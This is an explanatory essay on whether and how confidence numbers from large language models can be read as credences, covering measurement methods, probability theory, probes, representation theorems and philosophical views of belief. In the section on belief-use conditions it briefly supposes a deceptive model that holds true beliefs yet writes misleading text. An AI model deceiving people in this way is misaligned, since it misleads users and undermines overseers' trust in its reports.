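# Reading and checking credences attributed to AI systems

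## What a credence is and which numbers an AI system can give

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea to describe people, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reports that a model is "80% confident" of something have become common, but their meaning depends a good deal on where the number came from.

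The question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" is adapted from the running example in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024). The correct answer is yes. A researcher who asks a language model this question can get five different numbers.

| Number | What the researcher does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and reads the reply | 95% |
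| Answer probability | Reads off the probability that the model's output layer gives to "Yes" | 0.80 |
| Answer frequency | Asks the question 100 times and counts the answers | 83 of 100 |
| Revealed probability | Offers points for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and the option to pass, and watches what the model chooses | between 0.67 and 0.80 |
| Decoded confidence | Feeds the network's internal activations to a separate readout | 0.88 |

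The results in the last column don't come from a real model, but such numbers do disagree in real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and an activation readout in five small models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two signals (0.086, where 1 would mean that they ranked the questions identically).

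### Credences and the rules for them

People hold credences in propositions. A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, so "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "The director of Fight Club was Fincher" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same possibilities express one proposition, and a person can have only one credence in it. Language models operate on wording, and many of the problems in later sections start from this mismatch.

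The probability axioms are the most widely accepted rules for how a rational agent's credences fit together. As Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, sets them out, a credence function $c$ satisfies them when:

- $c(X) \geq 0$ for every proposition $X$;
- $c(T) = 1$ for every tautology $T$, such as "Fincher directed Fight Club or he did not";
- $c(X \text{ or } Y) = c(X) + c(Y)$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ cannot both be true.

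The axioms require someone with credence 0.8 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* to have credence 0.2 that he did not, and at least 0.8 that he directed either *Fight Club* or *Jaws*. An agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation violates the axioms. If it bets at those prices, it will accept a pair of bets that together lose money whether or not the claim is true (a Dutch book). Credences can satisfy the axioms and still be inaccurate, such as 0.05 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and 0.95 that he did not.

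Bayes's rule covers change. Write $c(H \mid E)$ for the credence in a hypothesis $H$ on the supposition that some evidence $E$ is true. An agent that learns $E$, and nothing else, should adopt $c(H \mid E)$ as its new credence in $H$. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

$$\frac{c(H \mid E)}{c(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{c(H)}{c(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{c(E \mid H)}{c(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

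New odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen one died were about 1 to 114. Suppose we then learn that the person was at least 75. About 57% of those who died were that old, against 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 10. The odds rise to about 1 to 11, a probability of 0.082. Counting directly gives the same probability, since 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people of that age died.

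### How a language model gets from text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Software splits the question into tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers. The network's layers then revise these lists in sequence, carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones. The intermediate values are called activations. The output layer uses the final list for the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

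To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the question and runs the network again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the first draw might give "David" and the next "Fincher". The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it.

The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pre-training, developers feed the network passages of text, compare its distribution at each point with the token that came next, and adjust the network's parameters to make that token more probable. So an answer probability is, taken literally, the probability that the token "Yes" comes next after this particular text.

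Softmax ensures that the probabilities of the possible next tokens after one fixed text sum to 1 and obey the probability axioms. But the probability of "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the probability of "Yes" after "Did someone other than Fincher direct Fight Club?" need not add up to 1, because the two questions are different texts. The probability of "Yes" can also change when the first question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street point out that models do give different probabilities to rewordings of that sort.

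Even with the wording fixed, someone has to decide which tokens count. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.08, "Sure" 0.04, "No" 0.15 and "no" 0.03, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Counting only "Yes" gives 0.60. Adding "yes" and "Sure" gives 0.72, and dividing that by 0.90, the total for all affirmations and denials, gives 0.80. Keeling and Street object to the last figure, which looks the most sensible, because the 0.10 it leaves out may include words like "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the question as much as "Yes" does. They know of no principled way to include the probability of writing "probably" in a single credence.

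### Temperature and sampling

Before the program draws a token it usually applies a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution. If $x_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $T$ the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates and that they have probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 at temperature 1, a ratio of 4 to 1. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises that ratio to the power $1/T$. At temperature 2 the ratio is 2 to 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0.5 the ratio is 16 to 1, and the probabilities are about 0.94 and 0.06. The same network will therefore answer "Yes" to the same question about 67, 80 or 94 times in a hundred, depending on the temperature the user sets.

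The answer frequency also depends on the sampling method. Under top-p sampling, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, "Yes" is the only token in that set, so its answer frequency rises to 100 out of 100. An answer frequency published without its sampling settings is therefore nearly impossible to interpret.

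Keeling and Street suggest a default of sampling at temperature 1, the usual value in training, with no tokens excluded. This seems the least arbitrary choice. With these settings, the frequency of a one-token answer converges on its answer probability, differing only by sampling noise. The two can differ by more when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final "Yes" then depends on the reasoning produced in that run. Longer answers also need to be grouped by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouped them so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.

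### What post-training changes

A network that has only been pre-trained is a base model, and it continues text instead of answering it. Given the *Fight Club* question, it might well continue with another trivia question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the process, describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate them. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does this through a second model that learns to predict the human rankings. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip this step. Finally, the model may attempt tasks whose results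 a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training reinforces the answers that pass.

Reward-driven training changes what the answer probability means. In a base model, a probability of 0.80 on "Yes" estimates how likely similar text is to continue with "Yes". But if "Yes" is right in 80% of cases like this one, and training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, always writing "Yes" earns an average of 0.80 points per question. Writing it 80% of the time earns only 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The reward therefore favours pushing the probability towards 1, however uncertain the answer is.

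Nakkiran and colleagues found results consistent with this in three versions of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model. Answer frequencies matched accuracy fairly well in the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, but much less well in the version that had also undergone direct preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning presumably does less damage because it uses the same kind of loss as pre-training. However, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that under reinforcement learning, token-level confidence hardly separated right from wrong lines of reasoning at the start but did so clearly once the model had committed to a path, so the pattern is not simply one of decay.

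### Asking, offering choices and looking inside

A stated probability is also sampled text, so a model that writes "75%" on one run might write "80%" on the next, and temperature affects this variation. Studies also use different formats, and some use a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the model's earlier answer and instructs it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), without explaining its choice.

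Revealed probabilities rest on the old idea that people's confidence shows in what they will stake. Ghosh and colleagues gave their Qwen2.5 models a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. For an agent with credence $p$ in its answer, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so it gains by answering only if $p$ is above 2/3. A single choice therefore indicates only whether the credence is above or below that threshold, but varying the penalty can narrow the range. With a penalty of 4, the threshold rises to 0.80, so a model that answers when the penalty is 2 and passes when it is 4 behaves as if its credence lay between 0.67 and 0.80.

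Ghosh and colleagues treat this format as another way to ask for confidence, but its results can also be read as choices, and those choices fit poorly with the confidence the same models stated. When a model had stated a confidence of 90 or higher, it still passed 26.8% of the time. An agent that wanted points and was really that confident would never have passed. Perhaps the stated numbers were not the models' actual credences, or perhaps the models do not want points in any sense that would make the calculation apply. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model cannot collect a payment and that it is unclear whether it would care about one.

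They propose using a probe, a small separate model that receives some of the network's activations, but not the question itself, and outputs a verdict or a probability. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples, and the labels determine what its output measures. A probe trained on sentences labeled true or false estimates truth. The probes in the Ghosh study learned to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, so a high reading meant that the model would probably answer consistently, not that it would probably be right.

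Which of these numbers someone can get depends on their access to the model. A probe needs the network's activations, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities either. Outsiders can study such a model only through what it writes and chooses.

### Three questions about any of these numbers

Suppose the model writes "95%" and someone concludes that it is 95% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Is 95% a good guide to whether he did? Does it report a credence that the model has? Does the model have a credence in the matter at all? These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one. An almanac that prints "30% chance of rain" for every day in April may match the weather records perfectly without having any credence about rain. An overconfident quiz contestant sincerely reports credences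 that are a poor guide to the right answers. A poker player who says "fifty-fifty" while holding the winning hand has a credence but is hiding it.

Whether a number is a good guide to the truth is the easiest of these to investigate, because researchers need only a set of questions with known answers. They check calibration (whether 80% of the claims given 80% are true, for example) and how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who only wants to know when to send an answer to a human for review needs nothing beyond these checks, including a view about machine minds.

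We need other evidence to tell whether the number reports a credence. If all five numbers came from one state, they should rise and fall together, stay stable when the question is reworded, and shift when an experimenter alters the relevant activations. Good calibration is not enough, because a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues in 2022 that Keeling and Street cite. Scattered numbers do not rule out a credence either, since the methods of measuring it might be bad.

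The remaining question is whether an AI system has a credence to report. Experiments can help answer it only when combined with a view about what credences are. Probes show that activations carry information about which sentences are true. Keeling and Street accept this but call the evidence inconclusive, because a network can contain information that doesn't function as a belief, and a belief need not come in degrees.

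## Philosophical arguments about whether AI systems have credences

Keeling and Street defend three claims about attributing credences to language models. First, scientists who make these attributions mean them literally. Second, these credences plausibly exist, though nobody has shown that they do. Third, even if they exist, current techniques may fail to track them. One can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. For example, eighteenth-century chemists meant their claims about phlogiston literally and took careful measurements, even though phlogiston didn't exist.

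Most doubts about the techniques concern measurement. For example, nobody has described a mechanism that would make answer frequencies follow credences. Whether AI systems have credences to measure is a separate question, and the answer depends on what a credence is.

### What scientists mean by "80% confident"

A sentence like "the model is 80% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" looks like a description of the model. Scientists also back such sentences with measurements, which suggests they think there is something to measure. Keeling and Street therefore presume that the sentences are meant literally, and then try to rule out the alternatives. They argue that the sentences aren't shorthand for token probabilities, because scientists also attribute confidence about many things other than which token comes next.

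The engineering reading is harder to dismiss. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to attach a probability to each answer so that users know how much to rely on it. If those probabilities are calibrated, they serve that purpose whether or not the network believes anything. "Confidence" would then name a useful output, like a credit score.

Keeling and Street reply by citing the researchers' stated aims. Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted to train honest AI systems, and that such systems must faithfully evaluate their confidence in their own knowledge. Askell and colleagues said in 2021 that imitating a humble expert's answers was not enough. Researchers who worry about imitation must think there is something else to get right.

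This is good evidence about those researchers but weaker evidence about the field, since the quotations come from a handful of papers, and Keeling and Street allow that some scientists may speak non-literally. Someone can also want future systems to report their confidence honestly while regarding today's numbers as merely useful. A better test of whether authors mean the claim literally is what would make them withdraw it. If a model turned out to produce calibrated probabilities by copying a calibrated forecaster, a researcher studying honesty would have reason to withdraw "80% confident", but an engineer would not.

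Keeling and Street understand the literal reading to mean that scientists are attributing to AI systems the same kind of state that people have, with the same role in causing behaviour. One paper they quote compares two models with equal scores to two students who pick the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty. A brain and a computer can both have such a state if a credence is defined by its role (functionalism) and that role is computational. The computer doesn't have to be conscious. But if no state in the network plays that role, every literal attribution is false, however well calibrated the numbers are.

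### Credences as causes and credences as descriptions

Mentalists think that credences are real psychological states which, together with desires, cause what an agent does. Behaviourists, whose view is common in economics, treat a credence as a number that a theorist calculates from the agent's choices, and make no claim about what goes on inside the agent. Interpretationists are close to behaviourists but rely less on formal choices. They think a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires explain it best. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), name Dennett and Davidson as leading interpretationists and stress that on this view a system can't have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. To believe something, on this view, is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the belief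 were true.

Two quiz programs could give the same answers and accept the same bets but work differently inside. One contains a quantity that rises with the evidence for a claim and determines which bets the program takes. The other looks up every response in an enormous table filled in beforehand. Behaviourists have to treat the two programs alike, and interpretationists probably do too. Mentalists can say that only the first program has credences.

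Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to language models are mentalists, meaning that they take credences to be mental states rather than summaries of a model's choices. A behaviourist would support such an attribution by showing that the model's choices are consistent, but researchers mostly cite its stated confidence and its answers to repeated questions. They also hope to learn about a model's internal processing from its confidence, which they could not do if that confidence were only a number calculated from its choices. If Keeling and Street are right, the most important evidence is about what happens inside the network, although the behaviourists have the better-developed mathematics.

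### What the representation theorems prove

In a 1926 essay, *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey showed how to calculate an agent's credences and desires from its preferences alone. He began by looking for a claim $P$ that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake and finds exactly as likely to be true as false. Suppose the agent prefers outcome $A$ to outcome $B$, but doesn't mind whether it gets "$A$ if $P$, $B$ if not" or "$B$ if $P$, $A$ if not". Then $P$ works like a fair coin, and gambles on it make differences in value comparable. If the agent is indifferent between "$A$ if $P$, $D$ if not" and "$B$ if $P$, $C$ if not", then

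$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(B) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(C), \quad \text{so} \quad u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D).$$

Here $u(A)$ is the utility of $A$, a number for how much the agent wants it. Once the utilities have a scale, credences follow. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting $A$ for certain and a gamble that gives $B$ if some claim $X$ is true and $C$ if it is false. Then

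$$c(X) = \frac{u(A) - u(C)}{u(B) - u(C)}.$$

If $B$ is worth 100, $C$ is worth 0 and $A$ is worth 80, the credence in $X$ is 0.80. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, regards this as a solution, in many ways unsurpassed, to the problem of measuring partial belief.

Leonard Savage's later theorem is better known. It concerns acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. "Answer yes", for example, might earn a point if Fincher directed the film and lose two if he did not. Savage required the agent's preferences to be transitive (if it prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, it prefers $f$ to $h$). He also required them to satisfy the sure-thing principle: where two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, replacing that shared outcome with another must not change which act the agent prefers. Given these and a few further conditions, Savage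 proved that there is exactly one credence function $c$ obeying the probability axioms, along with a utility function $u$, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

$$EU(f) = \sum_i c(E_i)\, u(f_i)$$

where $f$ leads to outcome $f_i$ if event $E_i$ occurs. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

This looks like everything a behaviourist could want, since the theorem starts from choices and ends with probabilities. But the uniqueness holds only among representations on which the agent maximises expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the probability axioms. For an example of this sort, replace every credence $c(X)$ with $b(X) = 9c(X) + 1$, so that the scale runs from 1 to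 10. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in a claim and its negation become 8.2 and 2.8, which are not probabilities. Now suppose the agent ranks acts by

$$\sum_i \bigl(b(E_i) - 1\bigr)\, u(f_i).$$

Because $b - 1 = 9c$, this sum is always nine times the expected utility and ranks acts in the same order. The two representations therefore fit exactly the same choices. Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilistic credences is not necessarily the same as having them.

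A natural reply is that the two representations differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the draft *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott asks realists about credence whether this is so, because without an answer it is unclear what the probabilistic representation amounts to. The reply seems right for the 1-to-10 scale. But if the choice of numbers is only notation, then "its degrees of belief obey the probability axioms" describes partly the agent and partly our notation.

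Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems neither explain what credences and utilities are nor justify the rules that credences should be probabilities and that agents should maximise expected utility, though people have used them for both purposes. People regularly violate the theorems' conditions on preferences, so, read strictly, the theorems assign them no credences. We could define "credence" as whatever number best fits a person's choices, but that number may have little to do with how confident the person is. The justification then fails too, because showing that a rational agent chooses *as if* it had probabilistic credences leaves open which credences it has. Bradley complains that decision theorists rarely separate justifying claims about rational belief from measuring belief.

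In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek offered a counterexample to the behaviourist view that credences are constructed out of preferences. They imagined a monk who has trained himself out of all preferences. He still thinks rain more likely than snow, but he doesn't care what happens and would not choose one bet over another. The case is relevant to language models because Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that such models have preferences. On the behaviourist view, neither the monk nor a model without preferences has credences. If the monk is possible, such a model could have credences that no experiment on its choices would find.

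### Looking for the right kind of internal state

Suppose, then, that credences are internal states. Keeling and Street set aside a model's own reports as evidence for them, because training teaches it to write what people write, and people report beliefs. Abilities look like better evidence, but Keeling and Street think it is too quick to infer credences from them. For example, language models can move around a simulated environment using text commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are might be the best explanation, but statistical patterns in language might also explain this performance. Probes that predict truth from activations provide some evidence, but a probe would also succeed on a network whose desires happened to line up with the truth.

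Herrmann and Levinstein propose four further conditions that a state would need to satisfy. A state can satisfy each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the values a probe decodes should be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, since otherwise they could not help explain why the model performs well. A proper scoring rule would measure this for graded values. Accuracy is not enough, because a probe can score well by tracking something other than truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data for an early probe contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The problem is general because researchers can only score a probe on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties like "most Westerners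 believe this".

*Coherence* means that the decoded values should roughly obey the probability axioms, stay about the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. The test is too weak to single out credences, because other properties also pass it, such as what most Westerners believe, which is also fairly coherent.

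*Uniformity* means that one decoding method should work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found evidence against a strong version of this in 2023. The direction in a network's activations that separated true statements from false ones seemed to differ between statements about cities and their negations.

Finally, the network must *use* the state as beliefs are used, to guide action. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. An experimenter then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state. General tests are harder to design, because nobody understands a language model's overall algorithm well enough to say how its beliefs should affect its output. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest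 model and a deceptive one, but the two would produce very different text.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that these conditions are partly for the interpreter's convenience. They prefer accuracy to reasonableness because it is easier to test, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A system that stored its estimates in fifty different formats would fail uniformity but still have the estimates, so passing the conditions is stronger evidence for credences than failing them is against. If coherence is part of what makes a state a belief, then a finding of 0.75 for a claim and 0.30 for its negation could mean either that the model has irrational credences or that the numbers were not credences. People are mildly incoherent too, so small violations can reasonably be read as irrational credences, but there is no obvious point at which to conclude that the numbers are not credences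 at all.

### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world and, separately, whether they have stable enough dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that the models do represent the world, after checking them against five philosophical conditions. Those conditions are that internal states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arise from a process of selection.

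One of their main cases is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited those activations, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

A 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues bears more directly on credences. They trained networks on symbols from artificial processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would assign a probability to each hidden state and revise it after every symbol. The geometric arrangement of the networks' activations matched these probabilities. This answers part of Keeling and Street's complaint that an internal representation of truth need not come in degrees. However, the researchers built the processes themselves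 and knew in advance which probabilities to look for, so the result does not establish that a model has a credence about who directed *Fight Club*.

Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Models can learn that A is B but fail to conclude that B is A, and some researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of one-off rules. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are very complex and sensitive to context.

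Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether AI systems have dispositions to act. Coding agents now break a task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when it fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and goals. On the other side, the user supplies the goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that current training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The point about users seems weak, because an employee's tasks also come from someone else and she still has beliefs about the codebase. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be a more serious problem, since a slight change to the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. If behaviour is that unstable, there may be no single set of goals for the beliefs to serve. They think the issue will be easier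 to settle for those who define beliefs by internal states, since researchers can inspect the whole network, than for interpretationists, who have only its limited behaviour to go on.

### The case against

People often express doubt, usually for a reason. A network trained on their writing will learn that "I'm fairly sure" goes with some topics and "I have no idea" with others, so imitation alone could make its statements of confidence sensible and stable.

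Some sceptics go further and conclude that a language model knows nothing, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet we ended up with true beliefs about many things. This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor cannot track the truth. It is a much weaker defence of stated probabilities, because a network might track the truth internally and still express confidence by imitation.

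Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed the imitation argument in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor, using the game of twenty questions as one example. The model says that it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions, but it hasn't chosen one. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may well name a different object. If the player asked halfway through the game how confident the model was that its object was alive, "100%" would be the right answer for the character it was playing, but there would be no object for it to be certain about.

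However, actors have beliefs of their own, and they need them to improvise well. The example gives a strong reason not to treat the character's statements as the network's credences, but it leaves open whether the network has any.

A further objection is that the evidence may not fix what a system believes. Take the model that answers when a wrong answer costs two points and passes when it costs four. If it cares only about points, its credence lies between 0.67 and 0.80. But suppose it also dislikes passing, by as much as it dislikes losing half a point. Then it will answer at the lower penalty if

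$$p - 2(1-p) > -0.5, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.5,$$

and by the same reasoning it will pass at the higher penalty if $p < 0.7$. A credence of 0.60 fits this account and not the other, while 0.75 fits the other and not this one.

More choices would distinguish between these two accounts, but philosophers in the tradition of Quine and Davidson argue that some rival interpretations would fit all possible evidence. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract from 2026, applies this argument to AI. David Chalmers has proposed a running log of a system's beliefs as a research goal. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can each satisfy every constraint on interpretation, such a log would partly record the interpreter's own choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to allow only one interpretation.

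The same argument applies to people, and few of us conclude that people have no credences. But we can rule out many strange interpretations of each other because we have similar bodies, a shared history and much the same needs. We can't rely on these similarities when we interpret a language model, so the problem is worse.

### Whose credence it would be

Post-training changes a network's parameters, so a base model and the assistant developers make from it are, strictly, two different networks and could have different credences about the same film. The assistant also holds millions of separate conversations, and in each it may play a character that the user or developer described.

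Keeling and Street assume that any credences would be encoded in the network's parameters. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a different answer to the problem of instability, that every session creates a new agent. On this view, the agent playing chess on Tuesday would want to win and have no interest in the poem the same network was writing on Monday. They also consider the opposite view, that there is one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

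Whether the believer is the network or each conversation affects how to interpret an experiment. Suppose a researcher asks about *Fight Club* in 100 new conversations and gets "Yes" in 83 of them. If the network is the believer, she has sampled one believer 100 times, and the 83% might be evidence of how confident it is. If each conversation is a separate agent, she has polled 100 agents, all of which might have been certain of their answers.

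The philosopher Grace Helton, whose argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, holds that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in the face of strong counter-evidence. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so whatever they store cannot change. Its activations can change as it responds to new information within a conversation. On this argument, the parameters are more like a reference library, and any beliefs the model has are in its activations and last as long as the conversation.

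Researchers can test this question by giving a model a persona. A model told to play a flat-earther may say that it is 99% sure the Earth is flat. If a good probe still decodes "the Earth is round" as true, it makes sense to attribute different views to the network and the character. If the decoded value follows the character, there is much less reason to think the network has a separate view. In either case, a report that "the model is 80% confident" is incomplete unless it specifies the model version, the prompt and the point in the conversation.

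### Whether precise credences suit a limited reasoner

The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, which no finite reasoner can achieve. Chalmers gives two examples in *Probability and Propositions*. Smith is rational but can't see that a very complicated logical truth is true, so he gives it 0.5. Later he gets strong evidence for it and moves to 0.9. This seems sensible, but the axioms rule out both credences. Jones learns evidence $E$, from which $F$ follows only with the help of another complicated logical truth. According to the standard theory, he should now be certain of $F$, but he is not in a position to be.

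A language model is in Smith's position whenever it has to answer before it could have worked out the solution. If it gives 0.6 to the claim that some 40-digit number is prime, it violates the probability axioms, which require 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is not. But 0.6 may still be the best it can do with the computation it has.

Chalmers also shows that it isn't obvious when two sentences express the same claim. In the 1980s, someone wrote comic letters to Californian newspapers as "Wanda Tinasky". In a simplified version of the story, the scholar Don Foster starts with credence 0.5 that Tinasky was the poet Tom Hawkins. He then finds textual evidence that is 99 times as likely if this is true as if it is false, which raises his credence to 0.99. But on theories that identify a belief's content by the people and properties it concerns, "Tinasky is Hawkins" has the same content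 as "Hawkins is Hawkins", so Foster should have been certain from the start. Chalmers rejects those theories for this reason. In a coherence test on a language model, different probabilities for "Hawkins wrote the letters" and "Tinasky wrote the letters" may show only that the model lacks the information that they were the same person.

Precision is a separate idealisation. An output layer may calculate 0.8013 for a token, but that is the precision of the arithmetic, and it doesn't follow that the system has an opinion accurate to four decimal places. The main alternative is the theory of imprecise credences. It represents an agent by a set $C$ of probability functions instead of a single one, and the agent's attitude to a claim $X$ runs from a lower to an upper value:

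$$\underline{c}(X) = \min_{c \in C} c(X), \qquad \overline{c}(X) = \max_{c \in C} c(X).$$

With a single probability function, you might well give heads 0.5 both for a coin you know to be fair and for a bent coin you have never seen tossed. With a set of probability functions, you can give 0.5 for the fair coin and a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the bent one, which reflects how little you know about it. When evidence arrives, you apply Bayes's rule to every function in the set.

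Imprecise credences have their own difficulties. One is that learning something can make an opinion less precise. Let $H$ be "the fair coin landed heads", and let $X$ be an unrelated claim on which your credences run from 0.2 to 0.8. A reliable friend who knows both answers tells you that $H$ and $X$ are either both true or both false. For each function in your set,

$$c(H \mid H \text{ and } X \text{ match}) = \frac{0.5\,c(X)}{0.5\,c(X) + 0.5\,(1 - c(X))} = c(X).$$

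Your opinion about a fair coin has widened from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Philosophers call this dilation and disagree about whether it is a defect.

Decisions are a problem too, because different acts can be best under different functions in the set. Adam Elga's 2010 objection uses two bets. One wins 15 points if $X$ is true and loses 10 if it is false, and the other wins 15 if $X$ is false and loses 10 if it is true. Accepting both earns 5 points for certain. But an agent whose credences run from 0.2 to 0.8, and who takes a bet only if its expected score is positive under every function in the set, will turn down both if offered them one at a time. Defenders of imprecise credences have proposed other decision rules but have not agreed on one.

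A language model whose answer probability varies between 0.67 and 0.80 across rewordings may have an imprecise credence, but the spread could also come from a poor method of measurement or from a model that has no stable opinion. An agent with an imprecise credence responds distinctively to small improvements in its options. Researchers could offer an agent a choice between a prize if $X$ is true and the same prize with a known chance of 0.75. If its credence in $X$ is exactly 0.75, it is indifferent, and adding one point to either option will make it prefer that option. If its credence runs from 0.67 to 0.80, adding one point to either option won't settle the choice. This experiment is difficult to run on a language model because a model asked to choose will nearly always name one of the options, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as having no preference.

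## Experiments on stated confidence, answer probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers can collect stated probabilities, answer probabilities and answer frequencies from a model's output, without reading its activations. Each procedure involves choices that can change the result considerably.

### How researchers collect the three numbers

Researchers can get a stated probability by asking a model for its answer and its confidence together or separately. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) put both requests in one prompt: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) collected the answer first and asked about it in a separate step. Either way, a program then extracts the number from the reply, if there is one. In *Small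 Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), only one of five pilot attempts with SmolVLM, a small model that answers questions about images, produced a readable confidence figure. The model tended to reply with only an answer, such as "Pho."

Answer probabilities are easiest to collect from multiple-choice questions. The researcher looks up the scores for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and applies softmax to only those four scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of method for eight tasks in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*.

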